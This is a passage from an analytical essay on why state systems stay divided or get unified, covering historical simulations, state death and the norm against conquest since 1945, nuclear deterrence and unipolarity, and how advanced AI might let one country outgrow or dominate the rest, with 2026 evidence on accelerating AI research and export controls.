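*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) gives the steppe a different role, as the place from which chariots and cavalry spread. In the simulation, they make war more intense wherever they arrive, while rugged land makes it less intense. Large states need institutions that keep strangers cooperating, such as effective administration, but these take resources to maintain and tend to decay. Intense warfare preserves them because states without them lose.

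The researchers compared the model's results with a record of where large states existed in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model explained 65 percent of the variation between places, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. A follow-up statistical analysis, *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe...* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), linked large states to both a long history of farming and closeness to the steppe.

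In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) criticised the 2013 simulation because it started steppe warfare everywhere in 1500 BC and generated thousands of small, short-lived states that never existed. The simulation also failed to reproduce the sharp rise in the size of the largest empires after 600 BC. His own model starts mounted warfare north of the Black and Caspian Seas in 1000 BC and lets it spread over about 500 years. Farming states under threat improve their armies, and their neighbours then have to improve theirs. As the states grow richer, the nomads form larger confederations to extort more from them.

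States in Bennett's model also break up from within. Each has a class of warriors who live off the farmers' surplus. Once a state stops expanding, its warriors keep multiplying until the surplus can't support them, and the state splits in a civil war. About 30 percent of the simulated states end this way, including all the largest ones, and the others are annexed by their neighbours. States formed in such a split last about 200 years unless another state conquers them first. That is close to Arbesman's average for ancient empires, but he also found that old empires were no more likely to fall than young ones, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that builds up pressure over time.

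Bennett's model explains 73 percent of the variation between places. When he removed the nomads, very large states never appeared. When he instead replaced them with steady military progress that every state shared equally, the map filled with fairly large states, but none could dominate because they were equally efficient. In his model, the largest empires arise when an advantage reaches some states before others, and an improvement that reaches every state at once helps keep the system divided.

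### Simulated systems on imaginary maps

Political scientists had begun simulating whole state systems much earlier, on imaginary maps. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka's *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977) put states on a grid of hexagons and let them threaten neighbours, look for allies and take land from those they defeated. Unlike states in the fractured-land model, these states judged their chances before fighting, but a lasting system of many states was still the exception. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll's *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) extended this work by varying the rules that states followed, to find out which kinds of conduct helped states and systems survive.

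Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) simulated a mix of aggressive states and states that only defended themselves. Cederman found that defensive alliances and an advantage for the defender could make domination by one state more likely, even though both ought to help keep a system divided.

Suppose, for example, that 20 states have about 10 units of strength each, with small differences between them. If an attacker needs only a slight advantage, conquests start in many places and may soon leave four states with 50 units each, none of which can easily overcome the other three. If an attacker needs twice its victim's strength, almost no state can attack at first. But if one state reaches 20 units through luck or faster growth, it can conquer its neighbours one after another, because no other state has grown large enough to stop it.

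The same protection would keep the system divided if no state ever got far enough ahead to overcome it. Making conquest harder therefore lowers the chance that any state starts to expand, but it also means the first state to expand faces weaker opponents. Niou and colleagues' mathematical models of alliances leave out the second effect because they start with a few large powers already in place.

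### What a good fit can show

Turchin and colleagues and Bennett judged their models by whether large states appeared in the right places, which is a weak test of whether a system stays divided. Bennett defines a large state as one with more than 200,000 square kilometres. A Europe split between a large France, Spain and Poland therefore scores much the same as a Europe under one emperor, because in both cases nearly all the land belongs to a large state. Bennett reports that, after AD 500, his model wrongly fills Europe with a few very large states and makes it resemble East Asia. A model can therefore explain 73 percent of the variation and still be wrong about the difference between Europe and China.

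Simulations can show that a proposed cause is strong enough to produce an outcome. The fractured-land model does this for terrain, and it refutes the argument that terrain can't matter because China has more mountains than Europe. But terrain, invasions from the steppe and the spread of cavalry can each produce a large state in northern China, so a close match between a simulation and history doesn't show which of them was responsible. They may all have contributed, since the plain and the steppe are next to each other.

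A match with history is also weaker evidence for a model if the settings were chosen to produce it. In Bennett's model, nomads form a confederation when the farming states within their reach have six million people. He chose that number because it made the first confederation appear at the right time, so the timing of that confederation is no evidence for the model. The same threshold also produces a confederation on China's frontier at about the right time, around 200 BC, which is better evidence.

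The fairest test of the model uses places that weren't considered when it was designed. The basic fractured-land model failed this test in both Africa and the Americas. It produced several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, where there were few, and put the great American empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found plausible reasons for the errors. They had overestimated harvests in hot climates and ignored both the slow spread of maize through the Americas and the seabird droppings that fertilised Peru's fields. With these corrections, the simulated maps look much more like the real ones. But the researchers made the corrections knowing where the empires had been, so the improved maps are much weaker evidence than a correct first prediction would have been.

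## Nuclear weapons, stable borders and the state system since 1945

Every unification in Wilkinson's count happened before anyone had nuclear weapons. The years since 1945 resemble the present much more closely than ancient China or Rome does, so they should be a better guide. But they cover only 81 years of a single system, which provides good evidence about events that used to be common, such as one state conquering another, but little about rare events such as unification.

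### How often states die

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied two centuries of invasion and occupation, from eighteenth-century Poland to Iraq. She defines a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This is roughly what hegemony means for a single member of a system, but her definition is narrower, because a state whose government quietly follows another's orders still counts as alive.

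Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, puts the average rate of state death from 1816 to 1945 at one every three years. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. There were only about a third as many states as there are now, so each had a risk of death of roughly half a percent a year. At the same risk, today's world of nearly 200 states would lose about one a year.

Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq held Kuwait for some months in 1990 and 1991 until an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts as state deaths some occupations that did not change borders, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003.

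Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were most at risk. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that each rival fears the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia over it. A state's own power was a poor predictor of whether it survived.

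Diplomatic recognition also affected whether states survived. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them. African and Asian states with only commercial treaties were less likely to survive than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted European consulates and embassies.

All these state deaths happened while the system as a whole stayed divided, so the fall in their rate after 1945 does not show that unification became less likely. It does make it harder to unify the system as Qin and Rome did, because a state can't use its first conquests to make more if it can't keep them.

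### A norm against taking territory

Many scholars attribute the stability of borders since 1945 to a norm, a shared rule about how states should behave. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, defines it as a ban on using force to alter the boundaries between states. Governments wrote it into the League of Nations Covenant in 1919, the United Nations Charter in 1945 and later the founding documents of regional bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. By Zacher's figures, about 80 percent of territorial wars before 1945 led to a transfer of territory, compared with about 30 percent since.

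Safer borders also help explain why UN membership has nearly quadrupled. Fazal argues that independence became more valuable once leaders of new countries could expect their neighbours to leave their borders alone. They didn't first have to build an army that could defend those borders.

The political scientist Boaz Atzili found that stable borders can weaken states, because rulers who don't fear invasion can let the state decay. Mobutu did this in Zaire while he extracted its resources for himself. This is close to the reverse of Hui's account of ancient China, where the danger of war made states more efficient. If she is right, secure borders leave more states weak and make it less likely that one will grow strong enough to conquer the rest, as Qin did.

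Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) challenges the belief that conquest had almost ended by 1975. In a later book on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, he finds that large conquests became rare but small ones continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Now they more often seize a small area and hope that the victim won't fight to get it back, a tactic known as a fait accompli.

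States seldom gain territory through open threats. Altman's earlier count, reported in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, lists 112 successful land grabs by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016 and only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made a state give up land. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) think the land itself often has little to do with why states seize it. They trace many seizures to military officers who advance their careers by being seen to take territory. Conquests like these could hardly build an empire, since a few islands or a border post add almost nothing to the strength of the state that takes them.

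Douglas Lemke, in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), looked only at the developing world and found no fall in the death rate of sovereign states after 1945. The rate did fall for what he calls territorial contenders, groups that control land without recognition from other states. PRIO's review of his book gives Somaliland as an example. This is awkward for the norm against conquest, which ought to protect sovereign states first, although the comparison is harder because few countries in these regions were independent before 1945. Still, if the overall decline in state deaths depends on the developed world, where most countries joined one of two nuclear-armed alliances, deterrence may explain it as well as the norm does.

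Others doubt that a rule about territory is the right one to study. Declarations of war and peace treaties have also become rare, and O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, argues that all these changes happened because states came to regard war itself as illegitimate. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions when the territorial norm began. Nineteenth-century European powers denied that most non-European states were sovereign, but they respected each other's colonial borders and fought no wars with each other over colonial territory between 1815 and 1914. That restraint ended with the First World War, which is a reason not to assume that the present norm is permanent.

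### Ukraine, Greenland and the norm since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt to take over a whole recognised state since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Ukraine lies between Russia and the NATO countries, which by Fazal's account is the most dangerous kind of place for a state.

*Conquest Is Back* (March 2025, reprinted in full by Vandenbroeck in *Ukraine Today*) judges the norm against conquest by how other states react to violations. They reacted weakly to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and much more strongly to its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because Russia was trying to take the whole country, but many governments kept normal relations with Moscow. On this view, small seizures do the most damage because they provoke less resistance and each one makes the next seem more ordinary. Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 met almost no response.

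The essay cites the excuses states still make as evidence that the norm survives. Putin said that Ukraine was not a real state, and Rwanda denies any part in the fighting in eastern Congo. In January 2026, some American officials stopped making excuses. After a US attack on Venezuela, the White House adviser Stephen Miller said on television that the United States should have Greenland and that nobody would fight it over the island, Democracy Now! reported. The Nation (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered plans for an invasion, and that 85 percent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States. Later that month, discussion shifted to a "framework" agreement. In Chatham House's *Greenland, Venezuela, Iran* (2026), the lawyer Marc Weller warned that "sovereign" American bases on the island would cause legal trouble for a long time.

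On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), their joint declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine, which Russia was still fighting. In *Chasing Yalta*, Fried (2026) thinks American talks with the Kremlin may lead back to spheres of influence like those after 1945.

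In a world of such spheres, the great powers would stay independent of each other, while the smaller states would be under what Watson calls hegemony or dominion. The system would still be divided, but many of its members would have lost much of the benefit of independence.

### Why conquest became rarer

Nuclear weapons, the norm against conquest, American dominance, a huge growth in trade and the spread of nationalism to the colonies all arrived within a few decades of each other, so it is very hard to tell which of them made borders stable. The best test available is to look for cases that one explanation fits and another doesn't.

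Nuclear deterrence explains why the great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945, but it does much less to explain why Uruguay has survived as a small buffer between Argentina and Brazil, neither of which has nuclear weapons.

Nationalism makes conquered people hard to govern. About half of the states destroyed by force since 1816 were later restored, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of which ones were. None of the states Qin conquered was permanently restored. But resistance to occupation comes after the invasion, so it deters only rulers who expect it. Strong Polish nationalism didn't stop Germany and the Soviet Union from invading in 1939, and Putin seems to have expected very little resistance when he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

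Trade should reduce the gains from conquest, because a state can buy what it once had to seize, but it has not reliably prevented war or conquest. Europe's great powers traded heavily with each other in 1914, and commercial treaties did little to protect African and Asian states that had no other safeguard. Modern economies may also still be worth seizing. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from industrial societies, as Germany did from western Europe in the Second World War.

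Fazal attributes much of the norm's force to American power. Her book argues that the norm is partly a constraint the United States imposed on others because it valued stable borders, and that Kuwait owes its independence to American enforcement. If she is right, the norm should weaken as American support for it does, and the years since 2025 have begun to test this. The result matters most for small states, because whether the United States, China or Russia could conquer one of the others depends much more on nuclear weapons than on the norm.

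### Survival without allies

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do unbearable damage in return. Submarines and mobile launchers help because an attacker can't be confident of finding them all. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons allow even the losing side in a war to destroy the winner. In earlier wars, a state usually had to beat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities.

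Suppose a weak state has 100 warheads. The strongest state attacks first, destroys 95 of them, and has an 80 percent chance of intercepting each of the remaining five. The chance that it stops all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent, so it has a two-in-three chance of losing at least one city. If the conquest is worth 60 units and a city is worth 1,000, the attack makes sense only if the attacker can get that chance below 6 percent, and doubling the size of its army doesn't help it do that.

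In Niou and colleagues' model, balancing fails once one state has more than half of all resources. A secure second strike removes that threshold. Even the weakest state that has one doesn't need allies to protect it, so it can't lose its independence because an ally left the balancing to others or because everyone noticed the danger too late.

Waltz would classify building a nuclear deterrent as internal balancing, but deterrence doesn't require matching the leader's strength. In ordinary balancing, if the leader doubles its strength, the others have to find more strength to match it, alone or together. Deterrence requires only that a certain amount of damage get through, so fairly poor states can achieve it. Russia, which has nuclear weapons, has an economy barely a tenth the size of China's, according to The Korea Times, yet few people expect China to conquer it.

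Nuclear deterrence has gaps. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but no government is likely to start a nuclear war over a few islands. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falklands in 1982 even though Britain had them. Altman's finding that small seizures of territory continued while large ones became rare fits this account, though it fits other explanations too. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others have to hope that a nuclear-armed ally would take an enormous risk to defend them, so the old problem of unreliable allies remains.

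Nuclear weapons also can't hold a country together. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. A country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack depends on keeping its weapons hidden or protected, and more accurate missiles and better sensors, including ones that use AI, may make that harder. If deterrence failed between great powers, the result could be far worse than anything that followed when balancing failed.

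### The test after 1991

The Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival. Waltz, following balancing theory, predicted that this would not last. In 1993 he argued that countries with great-power economies become great powers whether they want to or not, and he expected Japan and Germany to do so. In 2000 he called unipolarity the least durable arrangement, though he still set no deadline for its end.

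William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that the unipolar system could last for decades. The American lead was so large, and covered so many kinds of power, that a coalition had little prospect of matching it. The lead was also obvious, which reduced the risk of war through miscalculation. Japan, China, Russia and Germany are close to each other and far from the United States, so any of them that armed itself to challenge Washington would alarm its neighbours first. Levy and Thompson's results on sea powers support the geographical part of the argument.

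In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2014) accepted that American dominance could last but denied that it would be peaceful. He argued that nuclear weapons already protect the other major powers from conquest, so they have less reason to build up their forces against the United States, provided it doesn't try to hold back their economic growth. Small states without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally lack this protection, and no other power restrains the United States when it quarrels with them. In an earlier article, Monteiro calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

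For about a quarter of a century, events fit Wohlforth's and Monteiro's arguments better than Waltz's. No coalition formed against the United States, and Japan and Germany remained its allies. China has since become a serious rival, which could count as late support for Waltz. But China rose mainly through economic growth that it would have wanted anyway, and it had no great-power coalition behind it, so its rise is very different from a group of threatened states combining against the strongest.

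The test is weaker than it looks, though. Russia and China had nuclear weapons throughout, so unlike states in 201 BC or 1700, they could survive American dominance without balancing against it. We can therefore infer little from their restraint about what they would have done without those weapons. The United States also never gained control of their foreign policies. In Wilkinson's East Asian readings, systems with a single great power moved to hegemony or empire at a rate of about 29 percent per 25 years. Even at that rate, such a system would have a 62 percent chance of getting through 35 years without either, so their absence since 1991 isn't surprising even without nuclear weapons.

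### How many great powers there are in 2026

The debate has shifted from whether American dominance would last to whether it is over. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth maintained that the world was still unipolar. A reply published by the Cato Institute summarises their argument as three claims: only the United States and China are plausible great powers on overall economic and military strength; China is too far behind in technology to be a peer; and other states are doing very little to balance against the United States, by alliances or by arming, though they would be doing so if there were two or more poles.

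The reply is that a great power has never had to equal the leader. Austria-Hungary in 1914 was backward and far weaker than the strongest state, but it is generally treated as a pole of the system that went to war that year. On this view, nuclear weapons and a favourable location also count towards a state's power, which improves India's position in particular. The reply does not settle whether the world is bipolar or multipolar.

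Lind (2024) turned the objection into a measurement. She took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 that historians broadly agree on, and calculated how each compared with the leading state of its day. The middle half of them had between 17 and 45 percent of the leader's GDP, with a median of 27 percent. She also used a composite measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, so that a large but poor country doesn't score too highly. On that measure the middle half scored between 8 and 28 percent. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, gives these figures for the two main challengers:

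| Share of the American figure | Soviet Union | China now |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 44% at its peak | 130% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 16% at its peak | 36% |
| Military spending | 100% | 32% |

The GDP figure for China must allow for its lower prices, because at market exchange rates its economy is still smaller than America's. Lind's conclusion that there are two great powers would hold even after a large correction to that figure. The Soviet Union spent as much as 14 percent of its GDP on its forces and China spends about 2 percent, so China could spend far more if it chose to. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also describes a shift to two great powers.

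Her case against Russia is less convincing. Russia falls below her threshold for military spending, and she adds that a great power would have defeated Ukraine. But the United States failed in Vietnam and was still considered a great power. Motin still counts Russia as a third great power, and on nuclear weapons alone it is level with the United States and well ahead of China. Chase-Dunn and Zhai describe a slow American decline along several dimensions of power rather than setting a sharp cut-off.

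These writers disagree partly because Lind wants to know which states can sustain a dangerous rivalry with the leader, while Brooks and Wohlforth want to know how free the leader is to act. Whether the world could be unified by force depends less on the number of great powers. None of these measures suggests that one power could disarm the others' nuclear forces.

### What eighty years can prove

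A long quiet period can come from a real change or from luck. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) examined the popular claim that war is in decline and found no long-run fall in how readily states start conflicts or in how deadly their wars become, although conflicts did start less often after the Cold War. Most wars are small and a few are enormous, so a small war always has some chance of becoming a huge one, and several decades without a huge one are not unusual. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the earlier record.

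A decline in some kind of event since 1945 is stronger evidence of a real change if the event used to be common. If states had kept dying at the rate of 1816 to 1945, perhaps 50 or 60 would have died since 1945. Only a small fraction of that number did. State deaths tend to cluster, as in the Second World War, so they are not 50 or 60 independent pieces of evidence, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

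Bids for mastery were much rarer. Dehio counts six, from Charles V to Hitler, or roughly one every 71 years. At that rate, there would be a 32 percent chance of seeing none between 1945 and 2026, and the chance would fall below 5 percent only after more than two centuries without one.

The period since 1945 provides almost no evidence about whether nuclear weapons make unification less likely. At the long-run rate from Wilkinson's systems, about 0.18 percent a year, a system has an 86 percent chance of staying divided for 81 years. If nuclear weapons had cut the rate to a tenth of that, the chance would be about 99 percent. The absence of unification was likely in either case, so it favours the lower rate by odds of only about 1.14 to 1.

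## How AI could change the forces behind balance and conquest

Advanced AI could change how difficult conquest is, how quickly one state can gain an advantage over others, and whether the others can stop it. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. No state has used such systems to build an empire, so the arguments rely on historical cases, some simple models and the first measurements from AI companies.

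### The price of holding an empire

Conquerors have always depended on people they couldn't fully trust. Qin's rulers couldn't monitor their officials well, and Charlemagne's nobles had their own armies. AI systems could read every tax return, watch public places and look for signs of revolt, and a ruler with one reliable system could copy it thousands of times. If robots could also do the work of occupying troops, a small state could hold a large province. Nationalist resistance, which helped restore many of the states destroyed since 1816, would be much harder to organise.

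But the occupied population and its foreign supporters could also use AI, and surveillance depends on cameras, power lines and networks that people can cut. Subjects would also be worth less to a conqueror. Rome took soldiers from the communities it defeated, and Qin took taxes and conscripts. A state whose machines do most of the work gains little from more workers. It would gain land, energy, minerals and factories, but it could buy or build some of these at home. In Gilpin's terms, both the costs and the returns of conquest would fall, and it isn't clear which would fall further.

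Distance will probably protect states less than it did. Cyberattacks lose almost no strength over distance, and drones don't need food, although they still need fuel, spare parts and somewhere to land. In the earlier three-state example, a loss of 5 units of strength per 100 kilometres kept the two weaker states safe beyond 400 kilometres. If automated supply lines cut the loss to 1 unit, those states would be safe only beyond 2,000 kilometres.

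AI could also make states quicker to balance against distant powers. Levy and Thompson argue that leading sea powers seldom faced coalitions because they couldn't march on their rivals' capitals. A distant country that could disable a rival's government with software, or occupy its territory with machines, would lose this protection from coalitions, and its current allies might begin to fear it.

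### Outgrowing the world

AI might let one country dominate the others without conquering them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could grow until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. This would give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The country could do this without breaking any international norm. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

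Economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. If they all grow by the same percentage, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects growth to get faster and faster once machines can do both intellectual and physical work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

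His illustration uses an economy that grows in proportion to the square of its output, *Y*:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², so that *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The percentage growth rate is *kY*, so it is higher for the bigger economy. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and two economies start at 1.2 and 1.0. Their initial growth rates are 12 and 10 percent a year. After eight years, the first economy has reached 30 and the second 5, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.2 to 6. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would still be 1.2.

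Trade changes the result, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, the same threshold as in Niou and colleagues' model of conquest.

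A trading bloc can work like a balancing coalition. If three economies start at 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 units and grow separately, the leader has 30 of the world's 40 units after eight years. If the two smaller economies instead merge at the start, they have 10 units after four years, and the original leader has 2.3.

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. That figure makes sense only if the rise applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since eight times the current American share of a quarter would be 200 percent. China could pass half instead, especially if superintelligence needs a massive industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce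 more than half.

The equation can't hold for long, since it gives the leader infinite output after eight years and four months. Energy, minerals and the time it takes to build things will slow growth at some point. If both economies hit a ceiling at 30 units, the second reaches it only 20 months after the first. The leader would then lose its advantage, unless it had used those months to do something lasting.

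Davidson suggests that a leading country could claim resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the solar system's energy, and the others could never catch up, even after copying all its technology. It is much less certain that a country with 60 percent could take nearly everything, because that depends on whether the first to arrive can keep the others out.

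### Copying the leader

Davidson finds emulation the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Qin copied Wei's reforms before overtaking it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, a published graph alone made similar systems easier to build. If a company sells access to its model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. They can also hack the company's servers, recruit spies, and reverse-engineer chips and robots.

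How much copying helps depends on how long it takes. The table continues the two-economy example and adds a country that copies the leader's economy with a six-month delay.

| Year | Leader | Follower growing alone | Follower six months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 12 |

The country that copies the leader does far better than the one that grows alone, but it still falls further behind. With a six-month delay, its output is 87 percent of the leader's in year five and only 40 percent in year eight. To keep the same share of the leader's output as growth accelerates, followers have to keep shortening the delay.

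They may find it harder instead. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will dwindle once AI systems replace human researchers, because people will no longer know the secrets. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But a burst of progress in software might run out before the leader had built many factories. If followers then obtained equally good AI, they would have years to catch up in industry.

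Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an open dispute between those who expect rivals to imitate quickly and those who think catching up will become slower and more expensive. The question also matters in a 2025 report on AGI and the world order by RAND, an American research institute, which presents eight scenarios that vary in how centralised AGI development is. In "Cold War 2", as geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, many developers reach AGI, which benefits America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and everyone else trails the United States.

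### Why a leader might share anyway

A leader that kept its AI secret would give up a lot. Davidson points out that AI supplies thinking, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. The quickest way for an American company to profit from AGI would be to sell its services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, whose existing factories could then make robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

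To outgrow the world, Washington would have to stop such sales and accept a poorer country in the meantime. Davidson doubts it is coordinated enough to do this, and excluding fellow democracies would offend many Americans. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

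The supply chain for advanced chips is another obstacle, because its essential steps take place in several countries. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories can't do without, and the United States would have to rediscover much of ASML's knowledge to replace them. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leading country. Even if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also separate its economy gradually.

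Shared supply chains give several states a veto over the leader's growth. But Ahmed and Chorev (2026) write in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that states increasingly regard deep interdependence as a vulnerability and have made autonomy their goal. Each country that builds its own chip industry becomes harder to blackmail, but if the leader builds one, the others lose a means of restraining it.

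A lead in technology may not become a lead in national power. In an interview with RAND (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr says French scientists were as inventive as British ones in the industrial era, but Britain pulled ahead because it had more private capital, more engineers who experimented with the new machines and, later, decades of reform that dealt with the damage from industrialization. He expects the AI era to reward countries that can adapt in this way. AI could also weaken the leading country if people fear for their jobs, let machines do their thinking or lose trust in each other. This is a serious possibility, since domestic trouble ruined several of history's strongest states, including Egypt in the third century BC. But Mazarr's examples took 50 years or more, and Davidson's argument is about what could happen in a few years.

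RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI and compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies. If that is right, a lead of a few months matters much less than the growth model implies.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

At the end of 2026, China's best models are some months behind the strongest public American ones, which is close to the six-month delay in the table. Such a gap is trivial at ordinary rates of economic growth. It would matter if AI progress became fast enough to bring a large advance every month, and there is now some evidence that progress is speeding up.

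For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR had unusual access to internal data at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

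The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure is the most relevant to a contest between states because it depends less on one company having a good year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

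Suppose the leader doubles its pace while a follower six months behind keeps the old pace. After a year, the follower would be 18 months behind, measured at the old pace. The gap would grow much less if the follower's AI also sped up its research, or if the follower could copy the leader's results. METR studied one American company, so we can't tell from its findings which will happen between the United States and China.

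Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the company's measurement, but both could be true if AI's help has mainly made up for research getting harder.

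Companies and governments have begun to restrict what others can learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although the executive order behind it describes a voluntary framework.

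These controls show that Washington can stop American companies from selling a model, which is one of the things Davidson thinks it would need to do. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and reviewing models before release is far less drastic than trying to keep the rest of the world poor.

### Finding the submarines

Weak states have used nuclear weapons to protect themselves from stronger ones without help from allies, but this protection depends on hiding enough of the weapons. AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers by searching large amounts of sensor data, intercept the missiles that survive a first strike, and disrupt the enemy's communications.

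In the earlier example, five of the weak state's warheads survived a first strike, and the attack made sense only if the chance of even one getting through was below 6 percent. The attacker's defences would therefore have to stop nearly 99 percent of incoming warheads. If better sensors helped the attacker destroy all but one warhead in the first strike, a 94 percent chance of stopping the last one would be roughly enough. But the weak state could double its arsenal. If two warheads then survived, the same defences would let at least one through about 12 percent of the time, and the attack would no longer be worth the risk.

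AI would also help the defender plan patrols, make decoys and guard its networks. The attacker has the harder task, because it has to find nearly all of the defender's weapons at once and can't rehearse the strike on the real target. Even so, a state that merely fears losing its deterrent may put its weapons on hair-trigger alert, which makes accidental war more likely.

A perfectly secure nuclear deterrent can prevent an invasion, but it can't stop a rival from pulling far ahead economically, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's growth isn't believable. A country left behind in this way would probably keep its territory and its government. But it might have so little to offer or threaten that the leading power could dictate its foreign policy, which would amount to hegemony.

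### Deterrence by sabotage

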